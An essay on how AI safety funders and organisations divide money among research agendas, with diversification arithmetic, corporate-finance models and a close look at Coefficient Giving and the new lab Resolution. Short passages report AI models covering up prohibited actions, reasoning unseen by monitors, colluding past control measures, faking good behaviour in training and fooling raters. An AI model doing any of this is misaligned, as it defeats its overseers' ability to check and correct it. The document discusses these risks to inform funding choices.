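Diminishing returns give a funder a reason to spread its money across several options. Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI risk, beyond a certain level of spending, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums and ten options, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Giving one sum to each option produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten to the best option produces only 2 × 5 = 10. Concentrating would do more good if the best option were more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky was comparing whole approaches to philanthropy, but the same arithmetic applies to research agendas that run out of good projects or good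 people.

The funder may also need only one agenda to work. Two agendas that each have a 50% chance of working produce one success on average, whether or not they are correlated, so a funder that values every success equally has no reason to prefer independent agendas. But the chance of at least one success is 75% if the agendas are independent and only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. A funder that needs only one success should therefore prefer independent agendas, even though it is risk neutral about the good it does.

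A simple model shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose each grant produces a random amount of good, independently of the others, and that small results are common and large ones rare (technically, the amounts follow an exponential distribution). The funder counts only the best result within each agenda, then adds up those best results. If grants to an agenda do v units of good on average, the expected best result from n grants is

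v × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The first grant therefore adds v, the second adds v/2 and the tenth adds v/10. The funder does best by making each new grant where it adds the most, which divides the grants roughly in proportion to the agendas' average values. With ten grants and three agendas that average 6, 3 and 1, the best split is six, three and one.

Spreading seems to do better in the model, but only because of what the funder counts. The table gives the expected total for the same ten grants under other assumptions.

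| What the funder counts | All ten grants to the best agenda | Grants split six, three and one |
|---|---|---|
| The best result in each agenda, added together | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Every result, added together | 60 | 46 |
| Only the single best result overall | 17.6 | 15.0 |

If every result counts, the funder should put all its money into the best agenda. It should do the same if only the best result matters, which is close to saying that one success is enough. This is because the model treats ten grants to one agenda as ten independent attempts. But real teams that share an agenda also share its central idea, and if the idea is wrong they all fail. When one success is enough, the case for funding several agendas depends heavily on this shared risk. Without shared risk, or a limit on how much good work can be done on each agenda, the funder could pay more teams to pursue its favourite instead.

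The exponential distribution also produces fewer extreme successes than hits-based giving assumes. With some distributions that produce more of them, the expected best result grows roughly with the square root of the number of grants. If the funder again adds up the best result from each agenda, the ideal split across the three agendas becomes eight grants, two and none. So the more a field depends on rare, very large successes, the more this model favours concentration. Gavin and Jan argue for spreading resources in *we can do better than argmax*, but accept that putting everything into one option is much less bad when a few options are far better than the rest.

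Gavin and Jan's main reasons for spreading funding concern what a funder doesn't know. This model, like Kitcher's, assumes the funder already knows how promising each agenda is. But a funder that always backs its current favourite never learns much about the others. Gavin and Jan recommend starting with substantial support for many options and narrowing the choice as evidence comes in. They add that a large funder has to think about how the whole field divides its resources, whereas a small donor can reasonably give everything to the best remaining opportunity. Their advice supports a broad portfolio of agendas early on, but it also implies the funder should cut some later.

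### Worldview diversification does not divide money among agendas

Coefficient Giving also has a policy of worldview diversification, which divides money among broad moral and practical outlooks. It lists four, with emphases on global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the interests of animals. The policy can keep AI safety from receiving the whole budget or none of it, but it doesn't determine how to divide AI safety funding among research agendas such as interpretability and debate.

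The main justification for the policy doesn't apply to research agendas either. Coefficient Giving now thinks the best argument for it is that there may be no common moral scale for comparing an animal's suffering with a human life or the survival of humanity. Two AI safety agendas often aim to prevent the same catastrophe, so a funder can at least try to compare them. Berger wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the organization tries to use shared units within each area of its portfolio so that it can optimize. A funder therefore has no reason to give an unpopular agenda a share of the AI budget simply because it represents a different view, unless the agenda also looks worth the money.

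### Nobody has counted the hits

Hits-based giving works only if it produces hits. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, found the idea plausible but worried that with poor selection it could amount to giving at random. A funder's grants would then do about as much good as the average project in its field, which might be less than a proven charity could do with the same money.

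Wildeford proposed testing this on the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000. A researcher could add up the good done by their greatest successes and divide it by their total spending. If the result was about as good per dollar as giving cash to poor people, he would be pretty convinced. He offered $1,500 for the work.

By March 2017 he had a volunteer, a $2,000 budget and a more detailed plan to compare 40 grants from ten large aid funders, half of them inclined towards risky bets and half towards proven programmes. He and a colleague would rank the grants without knowing who had made them. In August he reported that the project wasn't feasible, because most foundations had no public digital grant records and the rest usually had none from before 2000.

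Coefficient Giving has since answered with a list of successes. In his 2025 letter, Berger admitted that he had struggled for years to describe its track record crisply, then named its biggest wins, including more than 100,000 lives saved through global health grants and better conditions for over 3 billion farm animals. Coefficient Giving also names disappointments, such as mosquito-control research that hasn't yet saved lives and pandemic policy work that failed to secure most of the funding it sought. The achievements are substantial and the account of failures is fairly candid, but neither gives the total cost and value of all the risky grants, which is what Wildeford wanted to know.

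Karnofsky had suggested a rougher test in his 2016 essay on worldviews. If the organization backed ten very different causes and got no hits, he wrote, this would be some evidence that it was doing something wrong. It has done well by that standard, but we can learn much less from the test about its choices within AI safety, where the success on Berger's list is helping to start the field.

In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said that the early AI bets "have aged really well". There is some evidence for this. After AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a longtime Coefficient Giving grantee, to help analyse the breach. This shows that the funder was right to expect a need for AI safety experts, but not which research agendas will keep more capable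 systems safe or how many of its other AI grants achieved anything.

In an outside exercise, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to value that year's larger grants. Many of them assigned most of the value to a single grant. This hints at the pattern expected under hits-based giving, but the same researcher's estimates from two different methods often did not overlap.

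Other critics have asked funders to hire outside evaluators and to label hits-based grants in advance. Without labels, a funder can describe any success as a hit and any failure as an expected result of taking risks. Coefficient Giving's staff already forecast a grant's chance of success, so publishing those forecasts when it makes the grants would serve much of the same purpose as labels. If a hundred grants, each with a forecast of 10%, produced one success, outsiders could see that the funder had been either too optimistic or very unlucky.

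## What can an organization with several agendas do that a funder cannot?

An organization with several agendas can combine partial results from each, move researchers between them in the middle of a grant, and share costs that separate groups would each have to pay. A funder that supports separate organizations also reduces the risk of relying on a single agenda, but it doesn't get these other benefits.

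Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, makes the fullest recent case for pursuing several agendas in one organization. Three of its seven founders came from the UK AI Security Institute and four from Timaeus. They aim to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in one office in Berkeley. Resolution expects that combining its agendas will let them fill gaps in each other, help researchers exchange ideas more often, let teams share the costs of security and automation, and make it easier to raise money as a single large organization.

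### Agendas that fill each other's gaps

One of Resolution's examples combines debate with learning theory. Theorists can treat a debate between two AI systems as a game and look for its equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. A proof that both debaters argue honestly in equilibrium would be reassuring if training reached that equilibrium, but training adjusts a neural network in small steps and may never get there.

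For instance, a half-trained honest debater might give long, clumsy explanations and lose to one that has learned to sound confident. Training would then reward confidence, and both systems might get better at bluffing. Learning theorists might predict this problem, because they study which solutions training tends to find. The debate researchers could then change the rules or the order of the training questions until honest debaters won early enough in training to stay honest.

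Resolution's founders expect other combinations too. Singular learning theory might show when in training an intervention would most affect a model, but it can't show what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight could specify that behaviour, but its researchers need to know which shortcuts a model is likely to learn. Work on heuristic arguments, which includes estimating the probability of very rare model behaviours, has also produced conjectures in complexity theory that specialists from another agenda may be able to settle.

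Partial successes change the portfolio arithmetic, which has so far counted each agenda as either a success or a failure. Suppose each of two independent agendas has a 10% chance of complete success and a 30% chance of partial success. There is a 19% chance that at least one succeeds completely and a 9% chance that both succeed only partially. If researchers in one organization could turn two partial successes into a complete success half the time, the chance of a complete success would rise to 23.5%. If researchers in separate organizations could do so a fifth of the time, it would rise to 20.8%.

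With these made-up numbers, sharing an organization adds just under three percentage points. A modest loss of focus could cancel that gain by cutting each agenda's own chance of complete success from 10% to about 8.5%.

More agendas can be combined in more ways. Ten agendas form 45 pairs, though many of those pairs may not be useful to combine. If three organizations divide the ten agendas three, three and four, only 12 of the 45 pairs are inside a single organization. Researchers would still have to work with people at other organizations to find any useful combinations among the other 33.

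### Do the researchers need the same employer?

The founders' answer is that colleagues can exchange ideas faster than separate groups can. This matters to them because they believe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. Groups that share ideas every six months would have six exchanges in three years, while colleagues in the same building could have that many in a week.

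The founders' main evidence is their own experience. The UK institute's alignment team and Timaeus worked together before merging, and the founders say this was one of the driving factors behind the merger. Their collaboration is decent evidence that the two agendas complement each other, but weaker evidence that the researchers needed a shared employer, since they discovered this while working for different ones.

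A funder can pay for some of this contact without merging organizations, through joint projects, long research visits or shared offices. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization, runs a coworking space in Berkeley. Resolution plans to publish quickly and openly, except for work that could be misused, and to collaborate with other organizations. A funder would find it much harder to get one grantee's best mathematician to drop her plans for a month to help another grantee that is stuck.

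Resolution is too new to have results that help answer the question. The most convincing evidence would be an advance that two of its divisions made together and neither had planned to work on.

### Security, automation and a larger target for donors

Resolution wants AI systems to do much of its research, and its founders expect most of their impact to come from doing this well at a large scale. It needs access to the strongest models, but AI companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that have weak security. In some cases, others besides the company may also have a say in who gets access.

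Much of the cost of security is the same for a small group as for a larger one. If adequate protection cost each organization $2 million a year, ten organizations would spend $20 million and three would spend $6 million. A funder could pay for one secure facility for all ten, but the AI company would then have to trust staff from ten employers. Shared engineering may also save money, since a tool that catches mistakes in AI-written proofs could be useful to several agendas. A team that discovers a new way for automated research to go wrong can also warn the others.

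The founders admit that fundraising is a cruder motive. They set out to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if the early work went well. They expected this to be easier for one large organization than for several small ones. This benefits the field only if it brings in money that AI safety would not otherwise receive. It might, because a new donor with a lot of money and few staff can assess one large grant more easily than twenty small ones. Resolution hopes for such donors. It also recognizes that its size gives it an advantage over smaller groups, and it promises to argue for those groups with funders.

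### A federation with one main backer

The founders want to keep the qualities they think make small teams succeed, such as focus, opinionated leaders and little time spent on coordination. Research directors will therefore also have autonomy over their teams' culture and hiring. Candidate research areas include scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and "personas", the stable patterns of character in a model's behaviour. The final list depends on which directors join.

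This structure somewhat conflicts with the argument for having one organization. If the directors are free to ignore each other, Resolution may end up as several separate groups with a shared payroll. If Geoffrey Irving, whom they report to, pushes them to collaborate, they lose some of the independence the federation is supposed to protect. A good compromise may exist, but the founders will have to find it by trial and error.

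In July 2026, Resolution announced the terms of its grant from Coefficient Giving: a base of $108 million, and another $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder at the start. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to fund outside research and shared infrastructure.

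The dominant funder has therefore paid for diversification inside a grantee, although it could have funded separate groups with different agendas. It clearly doesn't think its own portfolio makes a grantee's portfolio pointless. But the grant is weak evidence that it prefers this structure, because it may have just wanted to support these researchers, who chose the structure. Coefficient Giving is also seeking founders for new initiatives through *Project Tailwind*, a call that was open in September 2026, to take on unsolved problems "that no one owns."

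About a third of Resolution's funding is conditional, but the conditions concern the organization's growth and computing needs rather than whether any particular agenda is working. Irving and his directors will make most of the decisions about which agenda deserves more money.

### Moving resources to the winners

Economists call the competition for money inside a diversified company an internal capital market. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) compares a company's headquarters with a bank. A bank can refuse a loan, but headquarters controls the company's projects and can move money from one to another. Stein called this winner-picking and argued that it can create value even when headquarters can't raise extra money for the company as a whole.

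A philanthropic funder can also move resources between agendas, but mostly at renewal dates and based on reports from people who want the money. The head of a research organization can look at the failed experiments and ask someone from another team whether an obstacle seems fatal. If so, the head can move three engineers to another agenda the following week.

Suppose two agendas have had a year of funding and there are two equal shares of money for the next year. The promising agenda would have a 20% chance of success with one share and 32% with both, while the weaker agenda would have 2% and 3%.

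| How the head divides the money | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One share each | 22% |
| Both shares to the promising agenda | 32% |
| Both shares to the weaker agenda | 3% |

A head who knows which agenda is better gains about ten percentage points by moving the money. But one who picks at random gets an average of 17.5%, which is worse than leaving the budget alone. If q is the chance of picking correctly, moving the money is worthwhile only when

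0.32q + 0.03(1 − q) > 0.216

which means the head has to be right more than about 64% of the time. That is a modest standard for a manager comparing two shops, but perhaps not for a scientist comparing two theories about machines that don't exist yet.

Stein's model implies that internal capital markets may work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects. An expert in alignment theory can probably compare debate with learning theory more reliably than either with AI policy. However, agendas similar enough for one person to compare are also more likely to share an assumption and fail together. An organization may therefore have to give up some of its ability to pick the most promising agendas to diversify well.

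The ability to move money internally is especially useful when outside finance is scarce. Matvos and Seru found in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation* that American conglomerates shift resources between industries in response to shocks to the financial sector. A research organization that loses one of several donors could similarly protect its best agenda by closing a weaker one. Closing an agenda would not help Resolution much if it lost Coefficient Giving while it still had no other funder.

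### Why a weak team may get too much

Headquarters can also move money in the wrong direction. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) models a company in which strong divisions end up subsidizing weak ones, a pattern it calls "socialism". In the model, this happens partly because the chief executive wants to keep her division managers, who can improve their bargaining position by looking for other jobs.

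To keep a manager, the chief executive has to satisfy

w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r)

where w is the manager's extra pay and I is the investment in his division. The division produces θk(I), so θ measures how productive it is, and γ is the small fraction of this output that the manager enjoys as a personal benefit, such as prestige. On the other side, g(r) is the value of the outside job he could get after putting effort r into making himself attractive to other employers.

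The manager of a strong division enjoys running it enough that he will probably stay without extra pay. In a weak division θ is low, so the chief executive has to raise either the manager's pay, w, or the division's investment, I. The investors would rather she raised his pay. But she can use part of any money saved on pay for things she wants, while the investment budget has to go to one division or another anyway. She therefore gives the weak division more investment than is justified. Its manager also has more reason to seek outside offers, because he gives up less by spending an hour away from productive work.

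In a research organization, the director of a fading agenda might spend more time giving talks and receive an offer from an AI company. Resolution pays well above the norms for non-profits and universities, but it won't match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff. A head who can't match the offer in money can still promise the director four more researchers and a larger share of the computing budget, and everyone involved may sincerely believe this protects a slow, important agenda.

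Some evidence of such subsidies comes from companies. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) examined 165 conglomerates as they were in 1979. Divisions in manufacturing industries with good prospects tended to invest less than independent companies in the same industries, while divisions in industries with poor prospects tended to invest more. The pattern was stronger where top managers owned few shares. The head of a non-profit owns none, so a non-profit research organization has to rely on its head's commitment to the mission and the funder's scrutiny to prevent such subsidies.

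These comparisons are weakened by the possibility that divisions and independent companies differ in ways researchers can't observe. Scharfstein and Stein acknowledge that Chevalier raised this objection in 1999. They answer with a study by Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein, who followed the same divisions before and after they left conglomerates. The divisions' investment responded much less to their industries' prospects before they left. This is better evidence than a comparison between different companies, although conglomerates don't choose at random which divisions to let go.

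In the model, large subsidies are most likely when divisions differ greatly in strength. Scharfstein and Stein note that winner-picking might also be most valuable then, so an organization with one excellent agenda and three poor ones could gain or waste a lot, depending on how disciplined its head is. Breaking up the company would stop the weak division from taking investment from the strong one, but in the model the weak division's manager would still spend just as much time looking for outside offers. The founder of a failing single-agenda organization may also spend months seeking funding when the research needs attention.

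Even if the head always picks the right agenda, the power to move money between agendas can do harm. Brusco and Panunzi consider managers who value having money under their control. These managers have less reason to work hard if headquarters may give that money to another division, and the lost effort can outweigh the benefit of moving it. A research director might put off a difficult proof to produce something impressive before the next budget review. The head could prevent this by guaranteeing each area's budget for three years, but would then have to wait almost as long as a funder to move the money.

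### FAR.AI tries agendas before expanding them

FAR.AI began in 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, something between a funder and an ordinary research organization. At the time, organizations were pursuing a few agendas on a large scale, while many other agendas had only one to three researchers. FAR.AI hired engineers, junior scientists and communications staff to support agendas led by people outside the organization. It planned to invest more in the agendas that worked, and thought it might eventually employ some of their leaders.

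An organization with several agendas can give one of them enough staff for a serious trial before anyone creates a separate organization for it, and the agenda's leader doesn't need to know how to run an organization. If the trial fails, the engineers can move to the next agenda.

In one of its earliest projects, FAR.AI looked for ways to defeat AI systems that played Go at a superhuman level. Research on such vulnerabilities has since become a prominent part of its work, which fits the plan of expanding what succeeds. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it described its research as a portfolio and said it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others had committed the money in 2025.

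The funding shows confidence in FAR.AI, but it also pays for events, fellowships and a new technical governance team, so it doesn't measure confidence in the research portfolio alone. The announcement lists achievements but no agendas that FAR.AI tried and dropped. An outsider would need to see both to judge how well FAR.AI chooses agendas.

### Did the AI companies pick winners or drift together?

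Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, adopted a portfolio several years before Resolution existed. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that making advanced AI safe might prove fairly easy, require a large scientific effort, or be essentially impossible. In the last case, it saw its job as gathering evidence of the danger and raising the alarm. It wanted research that would be useful in all three cases, and described its plans as "short-term bets that we are prepared to alter as we learn more."

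Anthropic's interpretability work shows how an organization can alter a bet. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to building a precise MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. By December 2026 the team's priorities had changed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the previous year the team had moved substantially away from its long-term programme of fully explaining how models work. It now concentrates more on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at other levels of detail.

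Part of the reason was that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. People who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning may miss more as a result, so tools that inspect its internal activity are more urgent. Anthropic also needed the team to help investigate why its models had misbehaved in real incidents, including attempts to cover up prohibited actions.

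An organization with several agendas can redirect an experienced team without anyone having to close an organization or apply for a new grant. Anthropic did this after learning from its own models and incidents that one kind of interpretability had become more useful. An independent group devoted to the old programme would have had less access to that information and a stronger reason to continue with it.

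But Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems where it could measure its progress. The two teams' agreement is reassuring if both responded to good evidence, but if both responded to the same pressure for quick results, the field may have lost two teams' work on a long-term agenda for the same bad reason. Some important discoveries have no obvious use when scientists make them, so a team that wants results within 18 months will tend to pass over the research that leads to them.

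Resolution's founders hold the more pessimistic view of AI companies in general. They think safety research at these companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that people who join with other plans get drawn into urgent work. They fear the same could happen at Resolution, so they plan to make the portfolio part of its culture from the start and to support independent groups. Culture is a fairly weak protection against a crisis that seems to need everybody's help. A separate organization with its own money can more easily ignore the crisis, and a funder can deliberately pay for an agenda that the companies have abandoned.

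### One head, and a limited supply of researchers

Every agenda in a multi-agenda organization has to remain acceptable to the same leadership. Irving helped develop debate as a method of scalable oversight, and his colleagues chose to build Resolution around theory and automation. They invite researchers with very different approaches, but expect all of them to aim for principled reasons for confidence and to use automated research. The founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time. If it doesn't, all of Resolution's agendas could suffer at once, even if they use very different mathematics.

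The head's view of the whole problem also matters. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions could not make superintelligence safe, and Irving indicated strong disagreement (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). A head with Irving's view can still hire someone with Yudkowsky's, but may find it hard to keep giving that person a large budget when money is short. If the two worked in separate organizations, neither would have to persuade the other.

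A large new organization also competes for people. Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams already limits how much funders can usefully spend, and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. The harm depends on what its recruits would have done otherwise. If a researcher joins as a director and keeps leading her own agenda, the field does not lose that agenda. If she gives up a neglected agenda to work on someone else's, or never starts the organization she had planned, the field may end up with fewer agendas even as Resolution's portfolio grows.

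Junior researchers may also lose out. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, yet it wants to recruit some of the experienced researchers who might have mentored them elsewhere. Its founders worry about this because they think a steady supply of new ideas depends on contact between generations of scientists. They have asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-style positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

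## How independent are the bets in the largest funder's AI safety portfolio?

Unlike Resolution's research directors, Coefficient Giving's grantees don't answer to one head, but they all have to satisfy a small group of grantmakers who work together and hold many of the same views about where AI is heading. The funder can back far more bets than any single organization, but it loses much of the benefit if those bets tend to fail together.

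### What the portfolio contains

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, the latter through more than 200 grants, according to Berger's 2025 letter. Coefficient Giving's $409 million total for all AI giving also covers policy and fieldbuilding, meaning work that brings people into the field. Manifund gives a figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together.

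The average technical grant in 2025 was under $800,000. That could pay a few researchers for a year or two but would seldom keep a whole organization going, so the 200 grants don't represent 200 single-agenda organizations.

The 2024 portfolio was narrower. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million that year, about half of its technical giving, on benchmarks for AI agents, which are standard tests of what language models can do on long tasks they carry out on their own.

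An outside count of the grants on Open Philanthropy's website in late 2024 put 68% of $28 million in evaluations and benchmarks, which made the portfolio look even more lopsided. The count came two months before the end of the year and missed grants that had been approved but not yet posted, which explains at least part of the gap between $28 million and $46 million. It also relied mostly on the grants' titles. The true share was probably closer to half, though evaluation grants outside the agent benchmarks would raise it.

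Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was much broader. It covered 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and set a high standard for proposals in three.

| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether safeguards hold when a model tries to sabotage its developers |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when a model fakes good behaviour during training |
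| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Watching a model's internal activity for signs of harm |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Inventing a new agenda for aligning superintelligence |

Researchers in these clusters do quite different work. In a control evaluation, one team builds safeguards around a model while another acts as a malicious model and tries to get past them. Someone who works on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a neural network, may never run a control evaluation.

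However, 17 of the 21 areas and seven of the eight favourites are in the first three clusters, where researchers mostly run experiments on language models. In its detailed guide to the areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy prefers experiments to mathematics wherever experiments can answer the question. It makes an exception for problems such as ruling out misbehaviour on every possible input, and it expects theory to become more important as AI improves.

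The three areas with a high bar were new model designs that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks, and "moonshots", which are entirely new agendas for superintelligence. Open Philanthropy was cautious because it thought moonshots had failed to make clear progress and its staff might lack the expertise to recognize a useful proposal. But it also admitted that the assumptions behind its other areas might be "wrong or even confused". It had therefore set the highest bar for much of the work that could help most if those assumptions failed. Moonshot applicants could still ask for a three- or six-month planning grant to develop their idea.

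The call shows what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, which may differ from how it divided the money. Open Philanthropy also accepted proposals outside the 21 areas but gave them lower priority.

### How the mix comes about

Berger describes the organization's traditional way of choosing grants as "marginalist". The funder should move money to areas where an extra dollar does more good, until the returns are about equal. In practice, a grantmaker estimates how cost-effective a proposal is and funds it if the estimate clears a bar. Berger likes this rule partly because it doesn't depend on any particular strategy, so the funder can defer to grantees who know more about their own problems.

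This rule doesn't require anyone to plan the overall mix of projects, so the mix depends on who applies. If thirty good teams propose interpretability and one proposes learning theory, a perfectly fair grantmaker will fund thirty interpretability projects and one in learning theory.

Grantmakers also influence who applies. Many of the evaluation grants in 2024 went to applicants who had answered Open Philanthropy's call for work on benchmarks, so much of that year's concentration resulted from the funder's own request. Open Philanthropy drew up the 2025 list with its technical advisors and acknowledged a bias towards areas that its evaluators knew.

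The evaluators' backgrounds match the research areas listed in the call. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises fellowships with the grantmaking team, describes one program officer, Max Nadeau, as a former researcher in robustness and interpretability. Another, Jake Mendel, came from Apollo Research and also lists interpretability among his subjects. Transparency was the longest cluster in the call, and adversarial machine learning, which covers robustness, had the most favourites. This bias is reasonable because people judge proposals better in subjects they understand, but a subject that nobody on the team understands may stay out of the portfolio for years.

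This influence is probably growing. Coefficient Giving now usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications, according to Manifund. Berger also wants some staff to take responsibility for a whole problem, because many of the best grants were possible only after someone at the funder recruited a founder.

### Ten bets that share an assumption

Suppose ten agendas all assume that advanced AI will be similar enough to today's language models for experiments on them to remain useful. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda independently has a 20% chance of success. If it is false, they all fail.

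Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, so a grantmaker who assessed them one at a time would see nothing wrong. But the chance of at least one success is

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%

compared with about 65% for ten independent agendas. More grants of the same kind barely help. Twenty agendas would reach 49%, and even a thousand couldn't pass 50%, because the assumption is false half the time.

The usual measure of dependence makes this problem look small. Both of any two agendas succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, while two independent agendas would both succeed with probability 0.01. The correlation between them is therefore

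(0.02 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

Even a correlation of 0.11 makes the ten bets equivalent to only 5.6 independent agendas, which would have the same 45% chance of success.

A funder that needs only one success should therefore care how a new agenda relates to the ones it already supports. The new agenda raises the chance of at least one success only if it can work when all the others fail. The table shows what an eleventh agenda would add to the ten above.

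| The eleventh agenda | Its own chance of success | Added chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the same assumption | 10% | 1 percentage point |
| Doesn't depend on the assumption | 10% | 6 percentage points |
| Works only if the assumption is false | 10% | 10 percentage points |

An agenda that doesn't depend on the assumption would be as valuable as another conventional one even with only a 2% chance of success. A grantmaker who ranked the proposals by their individual chances would reject it. In principle the marginalist rule avoids this mistake, because the marginal return on a redundant agenda is low. But to apply the rule properly, the grantmaker has to estimate how each proposal would do if everything else failed, which is much harder than judging whether the proposal is good.

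The loss also depends heavily on how much the agendas rely on the assumption. If each had a 15% chance of succeeding when it was true and a 5% chance when it was false, the chance of at least one success would be 60%, only five points below the independent case. Some overlap is therefore tolerable, and the main danger is an assumption that would make most of the portfolio useless if it were false.

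### Shared expectations about future AI

Berger wrote in his letter that people with short timelines, who expect human-level AI within a few years, had predicted recent progress much better than he had. The leaders of Coefficient Giving and its AI teams were giving short timelines more attention. A senior staff member was building a team to prepare for them, and the organization was looking for ways to make all its portfolios more urgent.

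Expectations about when powerful AI will arrive and what it will look like affect many grants at once. If it is three years away, it will probably resemble today's language models, and a useful project has to finish soon. The 2025 call is consistent with this view. Grants for individual projects would typically last six months to two years, and every project had to study language models or offer insights that might plausibly transfer to them. If powerful AI instead takes fifteen years and is designed differently, work in several clusters could lose its value at the same time.

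Agendas in the call can also use entirely different methods and still fail at the same level of AI capability. Open Philanthropy warned that many techniques that might make early advanced AI safe would probably stop working later, because most of them need an AI that can't completely outsmart people. Control methods, for example, might fail once models can collude undetected or tell a test from a real opportunity. A sufficiently capable model might also fool the human raters whose scores are used to train it.

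In early 2025 the technical team concluded that the main shortages were now money and talent rather than useful research paradigms. This belief supported the expansion from $46 million to $157 million, since it implied that the funder could expect good results from spending much more on existing approaches. If it was wrong, some of the extra money paid for more attempts at ideas with the same flaw.

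Berger has good reasons for changing his mind about timelines. At the start of several different years, he half expected AI progress to slow, but it continued. He also admits that extending recent trends into the future is how people inflate bubbles. A funder can think short timelines are likely and still set aside money for research that would be useful only if timelines turn out to be longer.

Coefficient Giving says it supports work that seems useful across many possible futures. That is sensible for an individual grant, but it doesn't necessarily produce a diverse portfolio. A hundred projects that each do fairly well in every future may have a lot in common, and they may not include the specialized project that turns out to be needed in a particular future.

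### The same training, models and money

Many people also enter the field through the same programmes. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving helped start, now runs several cohorts a year, each with about 100 scholars, and admits 4% to 7% of applicants, according to Berger. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

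Coefficient Giving's technical grantmakers also mentor at MATS. The fellows they mentor may investigate grants, persuade researchers to take on neglected work, or write a section of a future call for proposals. The team counts participation in earlier mentorship programmes in an applicant's favour. Someone could therefore learn about AI safety on a course that Coefficient Giving funds, help write its next call for proposals, and later apply to it for funding.

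Each of these steps is a reasonable way to develop scarce expertise, but together they give people many opportunities to absorb the same views about which research is promising. People may not end up with the same views, and a good programme might expose scholars to more agendas than they would have found alone. Comparing the proposals that MATS alumni submit with those from other researchers would provide better evidence than the programme's size.

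The grantees also rely on the same few companies' models. The 2025 call offered funding for access to the most advanced models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outsiders use a model without having a copy of it. A company that raised prices, restricted access or hid some of a model's output could disrupt many otherwise unrelated projects at once.

Changes in the models don't always hurt every agenda, though. The call covered both research on chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down on its way to an answer, and tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic's newer models have shifted towards unwritten reasoning, which hurts the chain-of-thought research but helps the work on inspection tools, so funding both is a hedge.

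The bets could also fail together because they depend on the same source of money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Berger had predicted that AI fortunes would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, already have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations could cut funding for theorists and experimenters alike.

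One person whose comments Chen collected wondered whether this would matter, since safety funding might be worth much less if AI companies collapsed. That is plausible if they collapse because AI progress has stalled. But a price war or a government takeover could also destroy a company's value while leaving its technology just as dangerous, and the field would then have less money for an equally urgent problem.

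### Applicants respond to the funder's preferences

Researchers who need grants have a reason to propose what they think the funder wants. In 2025, Open Philanthropy made its preferences clear by advising applicants considering more than one area to avoid the three with a high bar and ideally to choose one of its favourites.

A researcher might have two ideas: a new theory that she thinks has a 10% chance of making an important contribution, and a control evaluation that she thinks has a 6% chance. She also thinks the funder is 20% likely to support the theory and 60% likely to support the evaluation. By her estimates, the theory has a 2% chance of both getting funded and succeeding, and the evaluation has a 3.6% chance. She reasonably proposes the evaluation, and the grantmaker never hears about the theory.

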